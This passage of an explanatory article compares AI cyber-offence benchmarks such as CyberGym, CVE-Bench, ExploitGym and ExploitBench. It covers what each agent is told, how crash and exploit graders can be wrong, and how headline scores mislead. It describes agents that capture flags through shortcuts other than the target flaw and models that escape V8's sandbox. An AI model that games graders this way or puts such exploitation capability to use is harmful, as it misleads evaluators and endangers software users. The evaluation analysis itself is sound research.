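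Knowing about the flaw explains only part of the gap between Detect and Exploit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Lunary, a platform for AI developers where users could delete other organisations' projects. In the Detect task, the agent gets the code, access to the server and two user accounts. In the Exploit task, it also learns which project to delete and how the grader will check that the project is gone. However, Detect is more lenient in one respect, because its grader accepts an exploit for any flaw the team has recorded in that version of the program.

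An agent can sometimes replace a hint with extra computing. On BountyBench's Detect task, the agents' combined bounties rose from $9,700 to $18,705 when they were told the weakness category, or from $5,825 to $8,830 counting each bounty only once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent without the hint could try the categories one after another. Codex CLI with o3 earned $6,630 with the category given, at an estimated cost of $98. If a wrong category costs as much to test as the right one, it could have tried about 68 categories per task before the cost exceeded the reward. That is far fewer than the whole catalogue but more than the 27 that occur in BountyBench. CyberGym's descriptions are harder to replace, because guessing the faulty function in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines of code would be much more expensive.

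### What "zero-day" and "one-day" mean

In ordinary use, a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about or haven't fixed, and a one-day is one with a public fix that many users haven't installed. In CyberGym, CVE-Bench and ExploitBench, where every vulnerability is already public, the terms refer to how much information the agent receives, and their definitions differ between benchmarks.

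In CVE-Bench's zero-day setting, Zhu and colleagues give the agent a web address, the list of eight attacks that count as success, and details such as the administrator's username. In the one-day setting, they add a description of the vulnerability from the National Vulnerability Database. The agent doesn't get the source code in either setting, although all the applications are open source.

In the one-day setting with five attempts, an agent designed for capture-the-flag puzzles succeeded on 2.5% of the tasks, and the best team of agents on 13%. Daniel Kang, Zhu's co-author, put the zero-day success rate at about 10% in an April 2025 talk. With 40 tasks, the difference between 10% and 13% is about one task, far too little to show whether the descriptions helped. Kang also said that an agent from the same laboratory had succeeded on up to 60% of an earlier set of 15 vulnerabilities, also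 in a zero-day setting. Two zero-day scores therefore aren't necessarily comparable, because the choice of vulnerabilities can affect the score more than the descriptions do.

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues give the agent an input that triggers the vulnerability but withhold the patch by default "to simulate realistic exploitation conditions". Researchers can include or remove each item separately. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley supply the patch but no triggering input, which they call a one-day scenario. ExploitGym's default resembles the position of a security team that has a crashing input and must judge how serious the flaw is before a fix exists. ExploitBench's agent has to produce the first crash itself, but the patch shows what was wrong with the code.

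| Setting | Source code | Text about the flaw | Help with triggering it | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym level 1 | Yes | Rewritten patch message | None | No |
| CyberGym level 3 ("one-day") | Yes, before and after the fix | Rewritten patch message | Crash trace | Yes |
| CVE-Bench one-day | No | Public database entry | None | No |
| BountyBench Exploit | Yes | Full bug report | Reporter's steps | No |
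| ExploitGym default | Yes | Description | Working input | No |
| ExploitBench ("one-day") | Yes | Short description | None | Yes |

In CVE-Bench, a one-day agent gets a web address and a paragraph of text. In CyberGym, it gets both versions of the source code, the exact change between them and a record of the crash. A reader needs to know what each agent was given before comparing two "one-day" pass rates.

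The information can also vary within one benchmark. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks come with a crash log, while others come with a description drawn from an expert's account of a working exploit, with the exploitation details removed. Wang and colleagues also gave Claude Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions that the other models didn't get, so its score isn't based on exactly the same starting information as GPT-5.5's.

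### When a level 1 score becomes a claim about finding vulnerabilities

Ding and Wu analysed a complete level 1 run by GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, or 85.3%. They estimate that the figure falls to 78.8% if the input must trigger the intended flaw. A news report might turn the 85.3% into "GLM-5.3 finds 85% of vulnerabilities".

A reader could safely conclude that the agent is good at reproduction. Given the source code and a short description, it can usually find the relevant code and build a file that makes the program crash there. The score is also weak evidence of skill at discovery, which requires some of the same work. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 at level 1 and also found more new vulnerabilities, though this compares only two models.

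The agent is given a description of the flaw, so it never has to decide whether a piece of code is safe or which part of a large project to examine. GLM-5.3's 85% pass rate therefore doesn't show that it would find 85% of the unknown flaws in a program. The test also doesn't penalize false alarms, each of which a security team would have to investigate. depthfirst argues that tests should measure the rate of false alarms for this reason.

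The score also can't be reliably converted into a discovery rate. GPT-4.1's level 0 score was 37% of its level 1 score, and the same ratio would give GLM-5.3 about 32%. But the BountyBench agents' Detect scores ranged from 0% to 26% of their Exploit scores, so the ratio depends on the agent and the benchmark. A level 0 run would remove the description but still credit the agent only for the target vulnerability. An accurate headline would say that GLM-5.3 reproduced 85% of a set of known vulnerabilities, mostly memory errors, from their descriptions and source code. For claims about finding flaws, depthfirst recommends tests such as *CyberGym-E2E*.

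## Crash tests as the measure of success

GLM-5.3 succeeded on 1,286 CyberGym tasks, meaning that its file passed one automatic test on each. Wang and colleagues count a task as solved if the file causes a sanitizer crash in the pre-patch version of the program and no sanitizer crash in the post-patch version. Nobody checks how the file works, so the pass rate is only as reliable as the inference from those two runs that the file triggered the target vulnerability.

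### Four possible outcomes

Each of the two runs either ends in a sanitizer crash or doesn't, which gives four outcomes.

| Pre-patch version | Post-patch version | Score | Usual reading | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | Success | The file triggers the target vulnerability | The patch also removed or blocked a different flaw |
| Crash | Crash | Failure | The file triggers a different flaw, or the patch is incomplete | The file triggers the target and, once that is gone, a second flaw |
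| No crash | Crash | Failure | The file triggers a flaw that only the post-patch version exposes | The crash happens on some runs and not on others |
| No crash | No crash | Failure | The file triggers nothing | The file triggers a flaw that the sanitizer can't detect |

While it works, the agent sees only the result for the pre-patch version, so triggering the wrong flaw gives it the same signal as triggering the target. Because it is instructed to stop at a crash, it may stop at the wrong one unless it compares the sanitizer's report with the description of the target flaw.

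Access to both versions of a program makes the crash test easier to pass. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapts CyberGym's tasks into 100 new ones. The agent gets the compiled pre-patch and post-patch programs but no source code or description. On 20 of these tasks, OpenAI's Codex passed the crash test 90% of the time with both programs and 55% of the time with only the pre-patch one. With the post-patch program, the agent can find where the fix is and run the grader's comparison before submitting.

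### What a pass establishes

Wang and colleagues write that a passing PoC "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability that the patch addresses". The two runs directly show only that a change between the versions stopped the crash. The quoted claim also requires that the change didn't affect any other flaw the file might trigger.

A patch can break that assumption by fixing two flaws at once, for instance when a developer adds the same missing check in two places. It can also mask another flaw without fixing it, if a new check makes the program reject the file before the flawed code runs, so the crash disappears. In both cases, an agent that triggered only the other flaw gets credit for the target vulnerability.

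The risk grows with the size of the change. CyberGym's median patch is seven lines long, so a typical patch is unlikely to include a second fix. In CyberBinGym, the paired versions differ by a median of 1,003 lines in about 30 files, some of them unrelated to the security fix. Wijayadi and colleagues compensate by requiring the expected failure in the pre-patch version.

An unreliable crash can also produce a false pass if it happens to occur in the first run but not the second. The grader in *SEC-bench Pro* therefore tries each file up to three times on each version and accepts a clean result only if every attempt is clean.

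Running the PoC on the patched program is still worthwhile. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 30 PoCs written with the help of language models, each with a script that reports whether the vulnerability was triggered. Seventeen scripts reported success, but 11 of those PoCs gave the same signal on the patched program. Some of the 11 had simulated the flaw and would have crashed with any version. The scripts also missed four of the ten PoCs whose signal appeared only on the vulnerable version. The study judged the scripts by comparing results on the two versions, so it shows how unreliable the scripts were but not how often that comparison is wrong.

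*SEC-bench Pro* tests the comparison against human judgement. Its team ran six combinations of model and scaffold on 344 vulnerabilities in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. They then manually inspected every PoC that the automatic judge had accepted, and every rejected PoC that had crashed the pre-patch version. They found 464 valid successes and compared several grading rules against them. The table gives totals across all six combinations.

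| Grading rule | Passes | False passes | Valid successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash in the pre-patch version | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Crash in the pre-patch version, clean exit in the post-patch version | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Language-model judge that reads the output from the pre-patch, post-patch and latest versions | 455 | 4 | 13 |

Adding the post-patch run removed three quarters of the false passes. Of the passes that remained, one in ten was still wrong.

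That rate comes from browser engines and a kernel, so it may not hold for CyberGym's smaller programs. The best figure for CyberGym comes from Ding and Wu. Their estimate implies that about 98 of GLM-5.3's passes (8%) didn't trigger the intended flaw, although defective tasks account for some of these.

### Valid files that fail

The opposite error occurs when a file triggers the target vulnerability but also crashes the post-patch version. In the pre-patch version, the sanitizer may stop the program at the target vulnerability. With that vulnerability patched, the program keeps reading the file and may crash on a second flaw. Because both versions crash, the grader records a failure.

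An incomplete patch has the same effect. CyberGym's builders located each patch with a single stored PoC, and a fix that stops one input may not stop every input that reaches the same flaw. Patching benchmarks share this problem, and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes the disappearance of the PoC's crash as a necessary but insufficient sign of a correct patch. It recommends adding the tests that developers write for their fixes. *PoCo* (2025), which generates exploits for blockchain programs, also validates them against the developers' patches, and acknowledges that a correct exploit may still work if the patch covers only one form of the flaw.

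Across all their CyberGym experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 crashes of post-patch versions, in 60 projects. They take these crashes to mean that the agent had triggered a different flaw from the target. But a file can trigger both, and they don't report how many of the 759 files had also triggered the target flaw in the pre-patch version.

To find incomplete patches, CyberGym used text-similarity software to compare the sanitizer's report for each post-patch crash with the report for the original PoC, and the researchers then read the closest matches. They found 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects (the paper's introduction gives 17). One was in GDAL, a geographic data library whose maintainers needed three commits to fix a single flaw in its handling of corrupted images. CyberGym had treated the first commit as the fix, and an agent produced a file that still crashed the program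 at the same location.

The team replaced the post-patch version in these cases with the first version that fully fixed the target. Eighteen is probably an undercount, because the search would have missed an incomplete patch if its crash report looked different or if no agent had happened to produce a suitable file. The replacements also add a small risk of false passes, because a later version contains more changes, any of which could stop an unrelated crash. They affect only 18 of 1,507 tasks, so they can hardly change the overall score.

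Of the 759 files, 35 still crashed the latest versions of their programs. Wang and colleagues traced these crashes to nine unreported vulnerabilities, which had been present for an average of at least 969 days. The other 724 files no longer caused crashes, but most had presumably hit real flaws that later changes removed. All 759 attempts counted as failures, so an agent that fails a task may still have found a real flaw.

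*SEC-bench Pro* reports a much higher rate of false failures, with the two-version rule rejecting 204 of the 464 valid successes, or 44%. The rule it tested is stricter than CyberGym's, so this figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for CyberGym. CyberGym requires only that the patched program not cause a sanitizer crash, while the rule in *SEC-bench Pro* requires it to exit cleanly. The stricter rule therefore also rejects a file if the patched program returns an ordinary error message or the run fails for technical reasons. Both rules reject a file if a related crash survives the patch, but *SEC-bench Pro* doesn't give separate counts for these three causes.

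The errors also penalized the stronger agent far more than the weaker one. On V8 tasks, GPT-5.5 with Codex had 49 valid successes and Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code had 23. Under the two-version rule they scored 18 and 17, so a lead of 26 tasks shrank to one. Such uneven errors can change the order in which agents rank, whereas a rule that is wrong equally often for every agent would preserve it.

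Running the file on a third version doesn't solve the problem. *SEC-bench Pro* tested a looser rule that accepted any pre-patch crash that disappeared in either the post-patch or the latest version, and this produced 61 false passes. The paper's language-model judge did better because it also uses the crash location and the type of error the sanitizer reported.

### The second score in CyberGym's first version

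When CyberGym first appeared in June 2025, a post-patch crash counted as a success, whatever happened in the pre-patch version. Reproducing the target vulnerability also counted, under the same rule as today. Wang and colleagues defined the benchmark's metric as the percentage of tasks with either outcome but reported the two separately.

With OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on reproduction and 2.2% on post-patch vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 scored 9.4% and 1.3%. If no task counted toward both scores, the combined scores would be 14.1% and 10.7%. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, only reproduction counts as success, and the two models' reproduction scores are unchanged. The 2025 reproduction scores can therefore be compared directly with the 2026 results, but the combined scores can't.

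The two scores diverged enough to justify separating them. Agents designed for capture-the-flag puzzles did relatively well at finding post-patch vulnerabilities, while OpenHands did better at reproduction. GPT-4.1 found slightly more post-patch vulnerabilities at level 0, where it had no description, even though its reproduction score was much lower there. Extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reproduction score by two or three percentage points on a 300-task subset, while its post-patch score fell by two. Some of these differences may be chance because the percentages are so small, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent that follows the description closely has less opportunity to find a different vulnerability by accident.

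The post-patch score was also a poor measure of discovery, because the post-patch version is out of date. Of the 540 post-patch crashes in the first version of the paper, only 32 still occurred in the latest software.

Unlike some implementations, the Inspect version of Wang and colleagues' benchmark has kept the second score, with separate columns for reproduced and new vulnerabilities. Its documentation defines a reproduced vulnerability as a working PoC and a new one as a PoC that also affects the fixed program. It is unclear whether a file that crashes both the vulnerable and fixed programs also counts as a reproduction, which it wouldn't under the ICLR rule.

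### Matching the type and location of the crash

In SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues instead count an agent's PoC as a pass if the sanitizer reports the right type of vulnerability at the expected location in the vulnerable program. Agents receive a description that includes a sanitizer report, so they know what they have to match. This information is closest to what agents get at CyberGym's level 2.

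Such a check rejects crashes in unrelated code without relying on the patch, so an incomplete patch can't cause a false failure. But one flaw can cause different kinds of crash. If a program fails to check a length, one file may make it read past the end of a block of memory and another may make it write there, perhaps in a different function. Wang and colleagues caution that the crash types in their benchmark may not reflect the underlying causes. A strict match could therefore reject a valid PoC, while a match on location alone could accept a crash caused by a different flaw in the same function.

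A related approach follows the program's execution instead of relying on a particular report. *PoC-Gym* (2026), which generates PoCs for Java projects, distinguishes PoCs that pass its run-time check from those that reach the known vulnerable code, because a PoC can produce the success signal without reaching that code.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands achieved the top PoC score on SEC-bench, 18.0%. Lee and colleagues compared more combinations of models and scaffolds, including two other programming scaffolds, SWE-agent and Aider, on a subset of 80 tasks.

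| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| o3-mini | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Each task in the subset counts for 1.25 percentage points, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three more tasks with SWE-agent than with OpenHands. With OpenHands, it solved 8.8% of the subset and 18.0% of the full set, which suggests that the subset was harder or that results vary a lot between runs.

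This pairing also has a published CyberGym score of 11.9% at level 1. The scoring rules may not account for all of the difference from 18.0%, because the vulnerabilities and the information given to the agent also differ. Nobody has published results for the same PoCs graded under both benchmarks' rules, which would isolate the effect of scoring.

### What sanitizers can and cannot detect

All of these rules except *PoC-Gym*'s rely mainly on sanitizers, and different sanitizers detect different errors. AddressSanitizer detects when a program uses memory outside a block or after freeing it. MemorySanitizer detects the use of uninitialized memory, which is the error in 287 of CyberGym's tasks. Developers can't combine the two in one build, so a file may crash one build of a program but not another.

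Checks of this kind suit C and C++, which leave memory management largely to the programmer. All but three of CyberGym's tasks come from projects written mainly in those two languages. Wang and colleagues defend this focus by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, in which memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. Those companies maintain browsers and operating systems that contain a lot of C and C++ code. The figure is a good reason to test for memory errors, but it doesn't describe the flaws in a typical web application.

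A sanitizer cannot check whether a program does what it is supposed to do. Every memory operation may be valid when a website shows one customer's invoices to another, a login page accepts an expired password, or an encryption routine uses a predictable key. Wang and colleagues name logic flaws and cryptographic weaknesses as areas for future work. Lee and colleagues write that web applications, operating system kernels and distributed systems need to be verified in other ways. *SEC-bench Pro* has since covered the Linux kernel by using a sanitizer made for it, but most web flaws have no equivalent sanitizer, so CVE-Bench's grader checks for damage to the site.

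### Why a crash is not evidence of an attack

Attackers can exploit some crashes but not others. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which shows in isolation that a program has violated a security property, from a proof of exploitability, which shows that an attacker can achieve something against a deployed system. A sanitizer crash is a proof of vulnerability. An attacker may still be unable to exploit the flaw because only someone who already has high privileges can reach it, because a mitigation blocks any further step, or because the error is too slight, such as reading a single byte past the end of a block of memory.

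Of the 34 new vulnerabilities found in the CyberGym experiments, 13 came from following a pointer that leads nowhere and 11 from exhausting the memory set aside for nested function calls. These errors usually just stop the program. That can matter a good deal for a server that has to stay online, but it doesn't give an attacker control. Only one vulnerability was a write outside a block of memory, which is generally a more promising starting point for an attack.

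In an early round of *SEC-bench Pro*, the grader ran every Linux PoC with full administrator rights. The team later took the successful PoCs for vulnerabilities that an ordinary user should be able to trigger and replayed them with an ordinary user's rights. Of GPT-5.5's 73 PoCs, 49 failed, as did 43 of GPT-5.4's 46. An attacker who already has administrator rights gains little from crashing the machine, so these PoCs were weak evidence of a threat.

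The agents did better in new runs that enforced the right privileges. GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98 tasks of this kind, and GPT-5.4 solved 48. The two rounds differed in other ways, including internet access, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Still, the early failures seem to have come largely from the success criterion, which gave the agents no reason to look for a PoC that worked without special rights.

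Wijayadi and colleagues compared crashing a program with attacking it by scoring both on the same 100 tasks. For an attack to count, the agent had to break into a running copy of the program and retrieve a flag.

| Agent | Passed the crash test | Retrieved the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

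The top two agents are three points apart on the crash test, but one carried out more than three times as many attacks as the other. The share of crashes that lead to attacks also varies with the type of flaw. Codex crashed the program on all ten tasks where the flaw was an invalid release of memory but completed only one attack. On 15 tasks involving invalid pointers, it caused 13 crashes and completed eight attacks.

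Some of the 100 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, which would widen the gap between crashes and retrieved flags for every agent. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 22 tasks on which at least one agent had retrieved the flag. Codex got no further than a crash on two of them, Claude Code on 13 and Kimi Code on 17. All 22 vulnerabilities were exploitable, but passing the crash test did not show which agents could exploit them.

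## Tests that require a working attack

CVE-Bench, ExploitGym and ExploitBench all require the agent to carry out an attack, but they check the result differently, so the same attack can pass one benchmark and fail another. CVE-Bench's grader checks for damage to a web application. In ExploitGym, the agent has to retrieve a flag, and another agent then judges which vulnerability it used. ExploitBench's grader records how far each attack got.

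### Checking a web application for damage

For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues narrowed the possible damage to a website down to eight outcomes, and an agent passes if it achieves any one of them. It can take the site offline, read files on the server, create a file there, read a protected database table, change the database, log in as the administrator, give an ordinary user more privileges, or make the server contact a forbidden address. The team left out deleting files because that often takes the site offline anyway.

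After the attack, the grader inspects the application, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's account. For example, it checks whether the home page still loads and when the administrator last logged in. For stolen data, it compares what the agent sent with the real contents.

An attack that causes harm outside the eight accepted outcomes counts as a failure, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may miss real successes. Some tasks also offer more ways to pass than others. All eight outcomes are possible in 24 of the 40 tasks, because the application has both a login page and a separate database. The rest presumably allow fewer.

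CVE-Bench's grader doesn't check which flaw the agent used. On a payroll application, the general-purpose scaffold AutoGPT logged in as the administrator through a flaw in the login form. The run counted as a success, although the target vulnerability was on a different page. Over five attempts, AutoGPT did better without a description of the vulnerability than with one. According to its logs, it had sometimes found flaws easier to exploit than the target when it had no description. A pass therefore shows that the agent broke into the application, but not that it exploited the CVE in the task.

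It is hard to tell how much the description helped, because the paper gives two versions of its main result. In the introduction, the best success rate in the one-day setting is 13%. In the results section, it is 25%, and 13% is the best rate in the zero-day setting. With 40 tasks, the two one-day rates correspond to five and ten successes.

Agents can also pass by using different skills from one another. A team of specialized agents, which had an automated tool for attacking databases, achieved 68% of its zero-day successes by reading the protected database table, while AutoGPT achieved none of its own that way.

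### Flags and the target vulnerability

For each target, ExploitGym generates a new flag that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. Wang and colleagues require the agent to capture the flag, but don't count that alone as success. A judging agent then reads the full record of the run, the task materials and every file the attacking agent produced. It rejects the attack if the attacking agent used an unrelated shortcut, such as a different flaw or a known public exploit.

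The table shows how many of the 898 tasks each model solved by each standard.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 (25.2%) | 157 (17.5%) | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 (23.4%) | 120 (13.4%) | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 (7.2%) | 54 (6.0%) | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 (4.0%) | 15 (1.7%) | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2.0%) | 12 (1.3%) | 67 |
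| GLM-5.1 | 11 (1.2%) | 4 (0.4%) | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 (1.0%) | 7 (0.8%) | 78 |

Together, the models captured 575 flags, and 206 of those (36%) didn't count as successes. Of the top two models, Claude Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 tasks on flags and by 37 on successes. At the bottom of the table, GLM-5.1 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 11 to 9 on flags but trails it by 4 to 7 on successes. Each model had only one attempt per task, so differences this small could easily be luck, and neither ranking is strong evidence of which of those two models is better.

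Wang and colleagues read some of the runs in which the agent captured a flag by exploiting another flaw. Most often, the agent had found a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the target and switched to it. Less often, it decided the target couldn't be exploited and searched the program for another flaw, usually by reading the source code and a few times by fuzzing.

There is a good case for counting all of these as successes. An attacker would take the easiest way in, so which flaw an agent used matters little to anyone who wants to know what it could do to a system. Finding a different flaw without being told about it is arguably more impressive, and Wang and colleagues call it "an important capability signal in its own right". Counting flags also doesn't require a judge.

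They still chose success as their main measure. Old software often contains several flaws, some of which are easier to exploit than the target and may be described in a model's training data. A flag count therefore depends partly on how many other ways into the program exist. One easy flaw might produce several flags, because the 520 tasks on ordinary programs come from only 161 projects. Requiring agents to exploit a particular vulnerability gives them all the same problem. It also matches the question a security team faces when deciding how serious a reported flaw is.

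The two counts measure different things, so it makes sense to publish both, as Wang and colleagues do. A percentage quoted without the standard behind it is hard to interpret. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, for example, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95% on ExploitGym, which corresponds to 233 tasks, more than either of the model's counts in the table. The score could count either flags or successes from a run with more time or a different setup, and the two would mean quite different things.

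### How far to trust a judging agent

ExploitGym's success count depends on the accuracy of its judges. Wang and colleagues used two, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. To test them, two of the researchers independently labelled whether the exploit triggered the target vulnerability in 59 runs that had captured a flag. They left out one run because both were unsure about it. The Codex judge agreed with the researchers on all 58 remaining runs, and the Claude judge agreed on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug.

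This is a strong result, though 58 correct answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of around 5%. The test also didn't measure whether the judges can catch an agent that copied a known public exploit, which is part of their job, because the experts' labels didn't cover copying.

In the full experiment, both judges assessed 313 runs and agreed on 294 (93.9%). Human reviewers settled the other 19. The 313 runs equal the total number of flags captured by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic helped to run the other two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge assessed those runs. So for 262 of the 575 flags (46%), the only judge came from the same developer as the model under test.

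A lenient judge could have raised Claude Mythos Preview's score, but probably not by much. In the test against experts, the Claude judge accepted 2 of 28 unrelated exploits, or 7%. At that rate, about five of the model's 157 successes would be wrong. Two errors are too few to give a reliable rate, but even if the judge had accepted a quarter of the unrelated exploits, the model would still have about 134 successes, more than GPT-5.5. When the two judges disagreed in the full experiment, neither was consistently more lenient.

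Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench without model judges. They argue that a judge has the biases and mistakes of its underlying model and may grade the same submission inconsistently. Inconsistency is a particular problem when developers use a benchmark to train models, because it makes the reward signal noisier. They also warn that a judge may not be able to tell whether an agent has demonstrated a capability or merely claimed it.

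That last concern applies less to ExploitGym, where the flag shows that the agent ran unauthorized code. The judge only has to decide which flaw the agent used. It isn't clear that a simple program could replace the judge. The program could rerun the exploit on the patched version, as CyberGym does with crashes, but exploits often depend on the exact memory layout. An exploit that used an unrelated flaw might therefore fail on the patched version just because the layout had changed.

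Lee and Brumley describe ExploitBench's checks as "aligned by design", but the checks on its upper tiers test what an exploit can do to the vulnerable program and don't seem to test which flaw made it possible. This may matter more with stronger models. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities less than three months old, and GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during that test.

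### ExploitBench's 16 capabilities

Lee and Brumley see exploitation as a series of steps. An attacker usually has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, turn it into controlled access to memory, get past the program's internal barriers and take over. ExploitBench tests for 16 capabilities along this path and groups them into five tiers, with tier 1 the highest.

| Tier | What the agent has to show | Capabilities | How the grader checks |
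|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the code that the patch changed | 2 | Records which parts of the program ran |
| 4 | Its input triggers the bug | 3 | Compares the vulnerable and fixed versions, or looks for a sanitizer report |
| 3 | It can control memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | Sets random challenges |
| 2 | It can learn about or control memory outside the sandbox | 5 | Sets random challenges |
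| 1 | It can redirect the program, or run code of its choice | 2 | Sets random challenges |

On the upper three tiers, an agent must prove a capability by using it on a challenge whose answer it can't know in advance. The grader sets three challenges, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds on all three. This blocks answers that the agent copied or worked out for a single layout. In their main test, Lee and Brumley found 429 submitted files that relied on fixed memory addresses, and none of them earned credit that way.

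A real exploit that works only some of the time also gets no credit under this rule. The authors accept this because they want to measure reliable exploits. Cheng and colleagues describe a bug for which the published exploits depended on chance, while Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had discussed the same plan with someone who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

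Agents don't always reach the tiers in order. In one run that Lee and Brumley published in outline, Claude Mythos Preview had control of memory inside the sandbox before it produced a crash, which belongs to the tier below. An exploit that works well may never crash the program. Some bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs, also rarely cause crashes because their first effect is incorrect code, so a crash test can easily miss them.

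The top tier is stricter than ExploitGym's flag in that it accepts code execution only in the part of V8 that a malicious web page would attack, and rejects some exploits that could have captured a flag. Lee and Brumley write that ExploitGym's method is better for counting how many bugs allow any form of code execution. Theirs is meant to show how close an agent gets to a real attack on a browser. Their check for code execution works only for V8, but similar methods can work elsewhere. *KEX-bench*, introduced in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), automatically checks for exploitation steps in the Linux and Windows kernels.

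### What a single threshold would have hidden

The next table shows, for each model and tier, how many of the 41 bugs the model used to demonstrate at least one capability in that tier. The last column counts only full code execution. These main results combine three runs per bug.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran arbitrary code |
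|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and Brumley conclude that public models routinely reach the faulty code and trigger crashes, but can't reliably escape the sandbox. The first claim is slightly overstated, because only four of the eight models triggered more than half of the bugs. Five models got further than a crash and gained some control inside the sandbox. GPT-5.5 got furthest, redirecting the program on one bug, but it ran arbitrary code on that bug only when the team used OpenAI's own scaffold.

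If ExploitBench had recorded only code execution, all eight public models would have scored zero in this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which controlled memory on 16 bugs, would have received the same score as Claude Haiku 4.5, which triggered only five.

A benchmark that only tested whether models could trigger the bug would have understated the difference between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 37 bugs and GPT-5.5 triggered 27, but the lead on code execution was 18 to 0. The gap is even smaller on CyberGym, where Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5, according to Machine Heart, scored 81.8%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also credits ExploitBench and ExploitGym with making large differences in capability visible again.

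The ranking of the public models also depends on the threshold for success. GPT-5.5 leads on triggering bugs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on controlling memory inside the sandbox. Kimi K2.6 triggered three more bugs than GLM-5.1, but only GLM-5.1 got further than triggering a bug, which it did three times.

Newer models show the same split between finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 adds that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

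Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, had its largest drop between any two tiers at the sandbox. It gained control inside the sandbox on 35 bugs but got out on only 21, so it failed to escape on 14 of the 35, or 40%. Once outside, it ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 21. Lee and Brumley write that the model met no boundary on the scale, but they are referring to the 21 bugs on which it got out. The figure of 18 out of 41 doesn't show on its own how often the sandbox stopped it.

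Averaging all 16 capabilities would lose much of this detail again, because it gives reaching a line of code the same weight as taking over the program. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the best averages on the public leaderboard were 9.90 for Claude Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. The first average is less than twice the second, but Claude Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 21 bugs and GPT-5.5 on two.

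The results above date from May 2026, and public models have since caught up. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the newly released model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reports ExploitBench scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score of 100% presumably means code execution on all 41 bugs. If so, the 23 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't fully exploit in the main test were exploitable, and it failed because of its own limits or the test's budget.

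A benchmark on which the best model scores 100% can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, however many tiers it has. On OpenAI's version with recent vulnerabilities, noze reports 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

Models that anyone can download have also improved. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Firefox isn't part of ExploitBench, so this result can't be compared directly with GLM-5.1's three partial successes in V8, but it makes the May results a poor guide to what public models can do now.

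### Where the published descriptions conflict

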